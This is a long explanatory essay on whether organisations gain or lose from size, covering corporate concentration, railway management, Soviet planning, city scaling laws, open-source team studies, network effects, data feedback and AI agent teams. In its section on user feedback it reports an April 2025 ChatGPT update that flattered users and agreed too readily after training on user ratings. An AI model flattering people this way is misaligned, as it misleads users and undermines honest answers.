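Firms also seem able to operate at larger sizes than they once could. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics to track American businesses from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018, while the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The rise was strongest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

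The rise in corporate concentration is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on firm size, but it does not show that large firms got better at coordinating. An earlier version of the study, *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2022), linked the rise to investment in research and information technology. These are largely fixed costs, so economies of scale could explain much of it. Profits as a share of sales showed no long-run trend, so large firms did not simply become more profitable as concentration rose. Kwon and colleagues also note that studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends, so the advantages of size may fade among the very largest firms.

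### Inventing the large firm

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that managers had to invent ways to run large firms, starting with the railways. In 1841 two trains collided head-on on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts, killing two people. The company responded by dividing its line into sections and setting out who was responsible for what.

By the 1850s, long railways cost more per mile to run than short ones, an apparent case of decreasing returns. Daniel McCallum, who ran the New York and Erie Railroad, blamed the lack of a proper system rather than the length of the line. He wrote that a superintendent could oversee a fifty-mile line in person, but that nobody could do so on a line of five hundred miles. McCallum gave each division its own superintendent, drew up a chain of command and had staff report the position of trains by telegraph every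 hour. By 1891 the Pennsylvania Railroad, which had developed these methods further, employed about 110,000 people, more than twice as many as the American armed forces.

Chandler's earlier book, *Strategy and Structure* (1962), describes how firms later dealt with a wider range of products. After the First World War, the explosives maker Du Pont expanded into paint, and lost money on it while smaller specialists made a profit. A single sales department had to sell paint to households and explosives to mines. In 1921 Du Pont gave each group of products its own division, with its own factories and salespeople, and left headquarters to set budgets and compare results. General Motors reached a similar arrangement by centralising. Its car companies had been almost independent, and the slump of 1920 left them with far more stock than they could sell. Alfred Sloan, who soon became president of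 General Motors, gave headquarters control over their finances and forecasts.

Both firms reduced the overload that Williamson blamed for limiting firm size, because their top managers no longer had to follow daily operations. This supports the idea that organisation is a technology that can improve. But, as with Dai's separately run divisions, a firm organised this way gains from size only through what its divisions share, such as finance and research. Chandler also studied mainly successful firms. In the 1960s, American conglomerates used divisions to combine unrelated businesses, and investors broke up many of them in the 1980s.

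New technology can move decisions up or down a hierarchy. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Software that gave plant managers better information was associated with more freedom to make decisions and wider spans of control. Internal networks, which made it easier to pass information to headquarters, were associated with less freedom for managers and workers. In Garicano's model, information technology helps people solve their own problems, while communication technology makes it easier to ask someone above them.

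Firms that buy such technology may differ in other ways, so Bloom and colleagues also used differences in access that firms did not choose. For example, companies nearer to the birthplace of SAP, the leading supplier of this management software, were more likely to use the software. The results suggest that better technology can make large organisations more manageable without making them more centralised.

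### Administrators and their work

Even if firms can reorganise, their administration might grow faster than the work. The naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson made this argument in a satirical essay in The Economist in 1955, using figures for the British navy.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
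| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

The navy went from one official for every 73 sailors to one for every 28. Parkinson argued that officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and that they make work for each other. In his account, an overworked official asks for two assistants, because a single assistant would be a rival, and all three then spend time commenting on each other's drafts. He estimated that staff grew by between 5% and 7% a year, regardless of the amount of work.

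The figures fit other explanations too. The navy had more complicated equipment in 1928 than in 1914, and governments may keep officials in peacetime so they can expand the fleet again quickly. Parkinson also chose a striking example. Later research supports one of the two parts of his claim much better than the other.

There is better evidence that administrations are slow to shrink. In *Growth and Decline Processes in Organizations* (1975), John Freeman and Michael Hannan studied school districts in California. The number of support staff rose with the number of teachers, but did not fall by as much when the number of teachers fell.

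There is less support for the idea that large organisations need proportionally more administrators. Peter Blau's *A Formal Theory of Differentiation in Organizations* (1970) found that larger American employment agencies had a smaller share of administrative staff. *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (2024) compares the number of managers with total size in Norwegian and Korean companies, American universities and federal agencies. It predicted that managers would grow roughly in proportion to size, with exponents close to 1, because a hierarchy limits how many people have to deal with one another. Cities lack such a hierarchy, and their number of lawyers grows with an exponent of 1.28, so doubling a city's population multiplies its lawyers by about 2.4.

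A count of managers leaves out the time everyone else spends keeping informed. *Information consumption and size in firms* (2022) finds that the amount of information a firm consumes grows faster than its size. A table in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents trained to work as organisations, reports that information grows with the number of employees to the power of about 1.3. When a firm doubles in size, information per employee therefore rises by about 23%. *Information consumption and size in firms* treats this as an economy of scale, in which each extra unit of information costs less. It could equally be a coordination cost, because people in large firms have more to keep up with. The exponent alone cannot settle this, since it does not show whether the extra reading makes anyone more productive.

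### One organisation for a whole economy

The Soviet Union tried to run most of an economy as a single organisation. By the 1980s it had about 130 million workers, roughly 60 times as many as the largest company today.

The Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, drew up tables that compared the expected supply of each major product with its planned uses. If steel was short, planners could raise the target for steel, but the steelworks then needed more coal, and the mines needed more steel. Planners had time for only a few rounds of these corrections. The economist Alec Nove, in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), put the number of distinct Soviet products at about 12 million. No central office could plan each one separately, so Gosplan set targets for broad groups, such as tonnes of sheet steel or square metres of glass. Factories met these targets by making the steel too thick and the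 glass too thin.

This was the problem Hayek had described, and conflicting interests made it worse. Managers asked for more materials than they needed and hid how much they could produce, because a good result one year would bring a higher target the next. Factories also employed fixers to obtain missing supplies through informal deals.

Reorganisation had made the railways easier to manage, but it did not do the same for the Soviet economy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev replaced most of the industrial ministries with about a hundred regional councils. The councils favoured their own regions over others, just as the ministries had favoured their own factories over other industries. The government brought the ministries back in 1965. By Western estimates, Soviet growth fell from 5% or more a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s.

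Soviet planning is good evidence that a human organisation can be too large, at least with the methods its planners had, but it cannot show at what size the problems began. Soviet factories also lacked the rivals and market prices that guide even a very large company. Heavy military spending and political repression further damaged the economy.

### Cities and companies

Cities are far larger than any company, and people in them seem to become more productive as the population grows. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues fitted power laws to many urban statistics in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007). Zarov and colleagues list those results alongside a later exponent for companies.

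| Quantity | Measure of size | Exponent | Effect of doubling size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface, Germany | Population | 0.83 | × 1.78 |
| Employment, United States | Population | 1.01 | × 2.01 |
| Wages, United States | Population | 1.12 | × 2.17 |
| New patents, United States | Population | 1.27 | × 2.41 |
| Private research staff, United States | Population | 1.34 | × 2.53 |
| Net income, listed American companies | Sales | 0.77 | × 1.71 |

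Superlinear scaling is common in urban data. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (Arbesman, 2008) reports that the exponents relating economic and creative output to population cluster between 1 and 1.5, with a mean of about 1.2. Infrastructure, such as petrol stations, grows more slowly than population.

Geoffrey West, one of Bettencourt's co-authors, reports in *Scale* (2017) that companies scale differently from cities, with the sales, profits and assets of American companies growing roughly as the 0.9th power of the number of employees. West's explanation is that people in cities are free to meet and try new things, while growing companies become dominated by rules and administration. Companies also die much more often than cities, which rarely disappear.

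None of these exponents measures returns to scale in the strict sense, because each accounts for only one input. If patents are proportional to population^1.27 and research staff to population^1.34, then patents are proportional to research staff^0.95, so returns are superlinear in population but slightly sublinear in researchers. The company row has a different problem, because net income also depends on prices.

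The exponent also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Suppose a town of 100,000 people earns $30,000 per person, while the centre of a large city has a million people who earn $40,000 each. Comparing their total incomes gives an exponent of 1.12. If the city also includes suburbs where another million people earn $30,000 each, the exponent falls to 1.05. *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (Arcaute et al., 2015) tested many boundaries for cities in England and Wales and found that income grew roughly in proportion to population under most of them.

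The results for cities also depend on the statistical method. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, Cosma Shalizi (2011) reanalysed American data and found that a power law fitted no better than other curves. Total output almost always follows population closely, since a city with ten times as many people has roughly ten times as much of everything. But output per head varied greatly among cities of the same size, and the remaining advantage of large cities came mostly from having more specialised, highly paid industries.

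This could be a real benefit of size, if such industries can thrive only in large cities. It could also come from sorting. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) points out that large cities with advanced industries tend to attract more skilled and better-paid workers. If a surgeon moves from a small town to the capital, the exponent for wages rises, even though the surgeon's pay stays the same.

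The contrast between cities and companies is therefore suggestive at best. A city is also closer to a market than to an organisation, because its firms compete, fail and copy one another without anyone having to coordinate them all. Even if cities have superlinear returns, that is not evidence that a single company of the same size would.

### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source software projects, which anyone can contribute to, have much more detailed records. Every change is stored as a "commit", with its date and author. Two research groups used these records and reached opposite conclusions about team size.

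In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied software projects, the largest of which had more than a thousand contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of people who made them. Commits scaled with the number of active contributors with an average exponent of about 4/3, so twice as many people made about 2.5 times as many commits.

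*From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 software projects with more than 50 contributors each. It measured output by the number of characters each change altered, and defined the team as everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. Output per team member fell as the team grew. According to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), it scaled as team size to the power of −0.86. Total output therefore grew only as team size to the power of 0.14, so doubling the team increased it by about 10%.

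The two measures can give very different results for the same project. Suppose 4 developers make 8 commits in a quiet week, and 8 developers make 20 in the busy week before a release. The five-day method gives an exponent of 1.32. Over the following year, the number of recent contributors grows from 50 to 100, mostly because of one-time contributors who each fix one small fault. Average weekly output rises from 14 commits to 17. The 295-day method gives an exponent of 0.28.

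Both methods are biased. A deadline brings out more developers and makes each of them work harder, so the short window can make an effect of the deadline look like an effect of team size. The long window counts people who made one change months ago as full members. The results of Scholtes and colleagues imply that the number of people active in a given week grew only as about the square root of team size. Much of the apparent fall in productivity therefore came from counting inactive people, although the output of those who were active also fell.

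Maillart and Sornette defended their result partly by pointing out that Scholtes and colleagues had studied only large projects. In their own data, superlinear returns disappeared above about 30 to 50 active contributors. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each method to both sets of projects.

| Method | Superlinear among Sornette's projects | Superlinear among Scholtes's projects |
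|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without its filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method mattered much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman could reproduce Sornette's results only by dropping every period in which the slope did not differ significantly from zero. This filter tends to remove shallow slopes, which raises the average. Scholtes's method was distorted by the start of each project, because developers often write a lot of code privately and upload it all when the project opens, making a tiny team seem to produce an enormous amount. Leaving out the first 330 days weakened the result, but most projects stayed sublinear. Even with both corrections, the share of superlinear projects differed by about 49 percentage points between the two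 methods. The different time windows may account for much of that gap, but Gut and Goldman did not fully test their effect.

The largest of these studies supports Scholtes. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) selected 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, to represent every range of sizes. They measured team size and output over the same 42-week window. After allowing for how people worked together, they found that doubling a team reduced output per member by 22 to 30%, depending on which of eight measures they used. Total output therefore rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.56, which gives an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.65. Developers were also less productive when they had to edit code other people had written, which fits Brooks's account of coordination overhead.

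Two of the eight measures suggested a best team size, 7 people for one and 19 for the other, but these peaks disappeared once Gote and colleagues accounted for patterns of collaboration. A random sample of projects would consist mostly of very small teams, so it could easily suggest that productivity rises with team size in general.

All of these measures count activity, and more activity isn't always more output. A developer who replaces 500 lines of code with 50 better ones may have done the most valuable work of the week. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Luigi Lavazza and colleagues that comes closer to measuring useful output. It used function points, which count what a program does for its users, and in most cases found no clear economies or diseconomies of scale. The choice of measure also matters for AI teams. In the agent organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained, lines of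 code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, while reactions to colleagues' messages grew as that number to the power 2.62.

Even the tool used to extract data from these records can affect a study's conclusions. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three studies of software teams and software quality with four different data-mining tools. The main conclusions of two studies held up with every tool, but those of the third depended on the tool.

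### A larger total without any teamwork

Sornette and colleagues proposed two explanations for superlinear output. In the first, people help each other, with one person's commit prompting others to respond and their responses prompting more. The second doesn't depend on such help. A few exceptional developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one, so typical output rises faster than group size.

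Only the first of the two explanations gives a reason to put everyone in the same organisation. As an example of the second, suppose a project has 100 developers, one of whom produces as much as all the others together. If it splits into two projects of 50 and everyone works as before, total output stays the same. The project with the exceptional developer will produce much more than the other, but merging them again would gain nothing.

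Success can also cause growth. Suppose developers make ten changes a week on an exciting project and five on a dull one, however many colleagues they have. If the exciting project attracts 100 developers and the dull one 20, they make 1,000 and 100 changes a week. Comparing the two projects gives an exponent of 1.43, although each new developer adds only their own work. The exponent can also be too low if large organisations take on harder jobs, such as running a national railway instead of a local one. Researchers cannot separate these effects using only records of size and output.

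Many of the records also leave out failures. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the top performers from a much larger population of projects. Business histories have the same problem. Managers who expect their firm to work badly at twice its size also usually don't let it grow that large.

Accurate records of the organisations of their time can also be a poor guide to what is possible. A statistician in 1855 could have shown that long railways cost more per mile than short ones, and concluded that railways had reached their limit. The figures would have been right, but they would have come from railways that did not yet use McCallum's system.

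## Field evidence on user data and network effects

A company with constant returns in its own operations could still gain from size through its customers, in two ways that people often confuse. One is the network effect, in which users make a product more useful to one another, as with telephones. The other is a data feedback loop, in which a company improves its product with data from users, and the better product attracts more use. For example, a map app predicts traffic better when more drivers use it, even if they never contact each other.

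### What a larger network is worth

Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, argued around 1980 that a network's value grows as the square of its number of users. As in Brooks's teams, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if every connection is equally valuable, a large network's value is roughly proportional to n². Its costs would presumably grow only in proportion to n, so a company that kept adding users would eventually make a profit, however large its initial losses. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong*, call Metcalfe's law one of the most dangerously influential ideas of the internet boom.

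They object that people value a few of their connections far more than the rest. Suppose someone ranks the people who email her by how much they write. If their value to her follows Zipf's law, the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Her total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is roughly the natural logarithm of n plus a constant. All n users get similar value, so the network's value grows as n log n.

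| Growth in users | Value under n² | Value under n log n | Exponent for n log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | × 100 | × 13.3 | 1.12 |
| 1 million to 10 million | × 100 | × 11.7 | 1.07 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | × 100 | × 11.25 | 1.05 |

Both rules are superlinear, but when a network grows from 100 million users to a billion, each user gets ten times as much value under Metcalfe's rule and only 12.5% more under the other. A smaller rival could make up for a 12.5% disadvantage with a better design.

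Value per user can also fall. The blog post *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, whose author refereed the article, argues that spam, quarrels and too many serious messages can eventually take away more value than new members add. Metcalfe replied in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking* that his law applied mostly to smaller networks and that nobody had tested it with numbers.

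Researchers have since tested it on Facebook and Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging services QQ and WeChat. In 2015, *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* found that n² fitted the two companies' revenue better than three other rules. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, repeated the test with later data. The table shows the typical error of each curve as a percentage of the range in revenue.

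| Revenue proportional to | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 14.8% | 16.9% |
| n log n | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| n² | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| n³ | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| n⁴ | 6.8% | 7.7% |

From 2013 to 2020, Facebook's monthly users rose from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion and its revenue from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion, so revenue grew roughly as the number of users to the power of 2.9. Connections between pairs of users can explain an exponent of 2 at most, which makes the test less convincing as evidence of a network effect. To explain the higher exponent, Zhang and Xu suggest that users also form groups. But they also report that Tencent's revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion in 2019 while its users fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion, so revenue depended on something besides the number of users.

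One likely explanation is that both companies got better at making money from the users they had. Advertisers were also moving their budgets online during these years. Facebook's accounts for the last quarter of 2020 show revenue of about $54 per user in the United States and Canada and about $4 in Asia-Pacific, although all these users belonged to the same network. Fitting a curve to one company over time counts the effects of everything else that changed as network effects. *Network Effects in Facebook*, which finds that the company's value per user rose even faster than Metcalfe's law implies between 2011 and 2017, has the same weakness.

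Like revenue, costs grew with the square of user numbers in the 2015 study and with the cube in the later one. Revenue in the later study was therefore roughly proportional to costs, so its companies have a revenue exponent of about 3 when users are the input and about 1 when spending is the input.

### Whether chat assistants have network effects

A student who asks a chat assistant to explain a proof gets the same help whether the assistant has a thousand other users or a billion. She can also send the answer to a friend who uses a different assistant. Network effects between users should therefore be much weaker for chat assistants than for telephones or social networks.

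Network effects could still arise indirectly. Software developers may write tools for the assistant with the most users, as they once wrote programs for Windows. However, Anthropic released an open standard for connecting assistants to tools in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, so a developer can write one tool for several assistants. OpenAI has also added group conversations to ChatGPT, which give people a reason to use the same assistant as their colleagues. This could create network effects, but the launch alone doesn't show how large they would be.

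Agents that deal with one another could have stronger network effects. If one company's shopping agents could bargain only with that company's selling agents, buyers and sellers would have to join the same network. They would not have to if the agents could use ordinary websites and email. Agents could also weaken existing network effects, because a buyer whose agent can check a thousand small shops has less need of one enormous marketplace. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may search more easily than people and know more about what is on offer, which would increase competition.

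### Why data can have increasing and diminishing returns

Data feedback is a more plausible source of increasing returns for AI companies, but the statistics of averaging limit it. Suppose diners' ratings of a restaurant typically differ from its true average by one star. The average of n independent ratings will typically be wrong by 1/√n stars, because the individual errors partly cancel. With 100 ratings the error is a tenth of a star, and with 10,000 it is a hundredth. Accuracy, measured as the reciprocal of the error, therefore grows with the square root of the number of ratings, an exponent of 0.5. The last 9,900 ratings improve the estimate by only nine hundredths of a star, which no diner would notice.

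*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) shows how a firm can still have increasing returns while it has little data. In the model, a firm uses data to predict a changing target, such as what its customers will want next month. Better predictions improve the product, so the firm produces more and collects more data from the extra sales.

A simplified version shows both effects. Let D be the firm's stock of data and 9 − 8/D the quality of its product, where 8/D is the squared prediction error, which halves when the data double. Suppose that each year the firm gains one unit of new data for each point of quality, and a fifth of its stock goes out of date.

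| Stock of data | Quality | New data in a year | Data lost in a year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 32 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 6.4 | 2.35 |
| 44 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |

Doubling the data stock from 1 to 2 multiplies quality by five and makes the firm collect data much faster, but doubling it from 32 to 64 would raise quality by only 1.4%, and the stock stops growing at about 44. A researcher who studied only the first two rows would conclude that data has strongly increasing returns.

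A new firm can get stuck early on because with little data its product is poor, so it sells little and learns slowly. It may have to sell at a loss or buy data from others to get started, and Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon's early losses of $2.8 billion. A firm may even give its product away in exchange for users' data. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that counting the value of such data would have raised measured American GDP by 3–6% a year between 2003 and 2018.

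Returns to data diminish in the long run because prediction error can't fall below zero and some events are random however much data a firm has. Old data also lose value as the world changes, and a firm that already predicts well loses a larger share of its knowledge. For some values of the model's parameters, returns diminish from the start. Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for data used in research, which could sustain growth by producing new ideas. A record of failed conversations may therefore be worth much more to an AI company if it suggests a new training method than if it only helps fix those failures.

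### Learning from everyone or from one person

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. Google Maps learns across users, since data on one driver's delay improves the next driver's route. A smart thermostat learns mainly within one user, because one household's preferred temperature is a poor guide to its neighbours'.

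When a product learns each user's preferences from that user's own data, customers become reluctant to leave, since a new supplier would have to learn those preferences again. But this learning does not improve the product as the firm gains customers. An assistant that remembers the work of ten million people instead of one million serves ten times as many people well, but none of them gets a better product because of the others. The total benefit therefore grows in proportion to the number of users, an exponent of 1.

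The two kinds of learning together can create a network effect. A customer loses more by switching as a service learns her habits, so she wants to choose the service that other people will choose, because their data will improve it later. Hagiu and Wright think this probably applies to Google's search engine, even though switching to Microsoft's Bing is free.

A lead in data may not last. In Hagiu and Wright's model in *Data-enabled learning*, two firms compete on price for the same customers, and each firm's product improves with use up to some maximum. Suppose the leader's product is worth 12 to each customer and can't improve any more, while a newcomer's is worth 9 now but would be worth 14 after a year of use. If both cost the same to supply, the newcomer has to undercut the leader by 3 for a year and can then charge 2 more than the leader every year. It wins if firms value next year's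 profit at more than 60% of this year's. The important comparison is between each product's maximum quality, which depends on the firm's methods as well as on how much data it starts with. Hagiu and Wright add that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

### Sales forecasts at Amazon

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's records to test whether more data improved the company's sales forecasts. They distinguished the number of products (N) from the number of periods each product had been on sale (T). Statistical theory suggests that the relative forecast error should fall as 1/√N + 1/√T.

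The forecasts improved as products stayed on sale for longer, but adding products made essentially no difference. One reason is probably that Amazon already had so many products that more of them could hardly help. With 10,000 products and 100 weeks of sales, for example, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.10, or 0.11. Quadrupling the number of products reduces this to 0.105, while quadrupling the number of weeks reduces it to 0.06.

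This counts against the idea that size alone improves forecasts. A retailer that grows can add products, but it still has to wait for more weeks of history. However, the study measured forecast accuracy, not profit, and a small improvement could still be worth a lot to a company with Amazon's sales.

### Search engines and rare queries

Search engines learn from what people type and which results they click. Another click on the first result for "weather" adds almost no information, but having more users helps with rare queries. If only three people typed a phrase last year, a hundredfold increase in users would raise that to about 300, and the engine could begin to learn which results they want.

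Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality*, tested how user data affects search quality with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They kept its algorithm fixed, varied only the amount of user data it could use, and had human assessors judge the results. More data about rare queries improved their results. Rare queries made up 74% of traffic and explained the overall difference in quality between search engines. A small engine could therefore match Google on every common query and still do worse on most searches.

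This study has the strongest design of these, because only the data changed. Klein and colleagues conclude that large search engines would need to share data for competition to increase, but that sharing alone would probably not be enough.

Schäfer and Sapi, in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied records from Yahoo's search engine. Results for a phrase improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when the engine had more data on those people's earlier searches. This is the combination of learning that Hagiu and Wright expect to produce network effects. But old records may add little. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little sign that results became less accurate when search engines shortened the time they kept users' records.

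Better results matter commercially only if people notice them. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports an experiment on why so many American desktop users choose Google. Asking Google's users to make an active choice between search engines raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Other users accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% then preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back. Google's share therefore seems to depend a good deal on habit and mistaken beliefs about Bing, as well as on the quality of Google's results.

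Allcott and colleagues also used Microsoft's records to estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, a small gain from a very large increase in data. This is consistent with the Cliqz experiment, because Bing already had far more data than Cliqz and would therefore benefit less from adding more. The estimate also assumes that Bing's algorithm stays the same, although Microsoft might design a different one if it had more data.

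### The Google search case

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The company had paid Apple and others to make Google the default search engine on their devices. The judge found that user data improve a search engine at every stage, from deciding which pages to index to ranking the results, and that these default agreements kept the data from rivals.

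According to the ruling, Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years, or about 16 times as much per month. By the square-root rule, 16 times the data would make a typical sampling error a quarter as large. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing, so Bing had no clicks to learn from for most of the phrases.

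Google argued that extra data soon stops helping. That may be true for common queries, but the figures on distinct phrases suggest that Bing had not reached that point for rare ones. The court's findings are good evidence that data gave Google an advantage, but they do not show that doubling the data more than doubled the benefit, a question the court did not need to decide.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some of its data on users' searches and clicks with qualified competitors, which can include companies that make AI assistants. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing until the appeal was over. The government then appealed too. If the sharing goes ahead, comparing the rivals' results before and after it will repeat the Cliqz experiment on a much larger scale.

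Sharing data could also have a drawback that such a comparison would miss. Hagiu and Wright show that firms may offer smaller discounts if they expect to have to share what they learn from customers. Customers could then be worse off, even though the weaker firm's product improves.

### What AI companies learn from users

Moggi treats data feedback in language models as one of the forces that concentrate the AI industry, but does not measure it. By contrast, Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* argues that developers can get training data from open sources or buy it, so access to data does not currently keep newcomers out. That argument covers the text a company needs to build its first model, but the feedback loop depends on records of millions of people using a model, which a newcomer can't buy so easily.

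AI companies want those records. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (Jennifer King and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025 to train on consumers' conversations and coding sessions unless they opted out. Business customers' contracts usually exclude their data from training, and with it much of the most valuable professional work. The policies show that companies expect to benefit from user data, but they don't show how large the benefit is.

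A chat is usually harder to learn from than a search. Someone who clicks on a search result and doesn't return to the results page has probably found what she wanted, and the next person may type the same words. Conversations rarely repeat exactly, and a user may leave satisfied with a wrong answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) trained models on users' reactions in public chat datasets. The training helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

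User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. More ratings would not have solved this, because the square-root rule applies only to random errors, and a preference for flattery that users share does not average out.

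Programming tools probably have the strongest feedback loop, because a company can see whether a programmer keeps the suggested code and whether the program passes its tests. Cursor makes an AI code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 it said that it was retraining the model behind this feature several times a day on users' responses. It reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49.

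That is a useful improvement, but Cursor is reporting on its own product. It also compared two versions of a model rather than two amounts of data, so the result can't give an exponent. Cursor could measure one by training otherwise identical models on 1%, 10% and 100% of its users' responses, much as Klein and colleagues did with Cliqz.

Records of agents at work may go out of date quickly. A transcript of an old model misreading an error message has little value once a new model reads the message correctly. Developers can also produce similar records without users, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek had far fewer users than OpenAI, but it used this method to train R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests in January 2025. Computing power can therefore replace user data in areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy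 to check, but it is a poorer substitute where only the customer knows whether the work was good.

Several assistants now remember a user's earlier conversations, which is learning within one user. After a year, an assistant may have stored details of someone's job, writing style and unfinished projects, and starting again with another would be a nuisance. That could help a company keep its existing customers without making its product better for new ones. But these memories are easier to move than a thermostat's settings, because a user can ask the assistant to write them out and then paste the text into another assistant. Anthropic began offering a way to import such memories in 2025. How much these memories deter users from switching is still mostly a guess.

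Competitors can also learn from a model by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an existing open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. This shows that a rival can sometimes acquire a valuable skill with very little data. It does not show that 1,000 examples can replace all of a leader's training, because the open model already had most of the necessary ability.

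Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they do not measure how much the three companies' models improved as a result. If the method works well, it weakens the data feedback loop, because a company has to let people use its model to learn from them, and every answer it sells can also become training data for a competitor.

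## Reports from large agent teams at work

Since 2025, several companies have described teams of up to 10,000 agents working on research, software and mathematics. These case reports show what a team of agents can do, but companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and most of the authors work for the companies that built the systems. To measure returns to scale, a company would have to run teams of different sizes and report what each one cost, and hardly any have done so.

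### A lead agent and its searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early case, a product that answers research questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the search, gives parts of it to several subagents, waits for them all to finish and combines what they found. Anthropic asked the system for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. It divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

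The team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test, but if it used the usual 3.75 times as many tokens, its output per token fell by about half. Its output per dollar may not have fallen, because the single agent and the lead agent were both Claude Opus 4, while the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, whose tokens cost a fifth as much at the time. The team would have produced more per dollar if Opus accounted for less than about 38% of the team's tokens, but Anthropic does not give the share. Even then, the gain would have come from using a cheaper model for the subagents rather than from using more agents.

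Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they can spend more tokens on a problem than one agent's context can hold. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 raised performance more than doubling the older model's tokens did.

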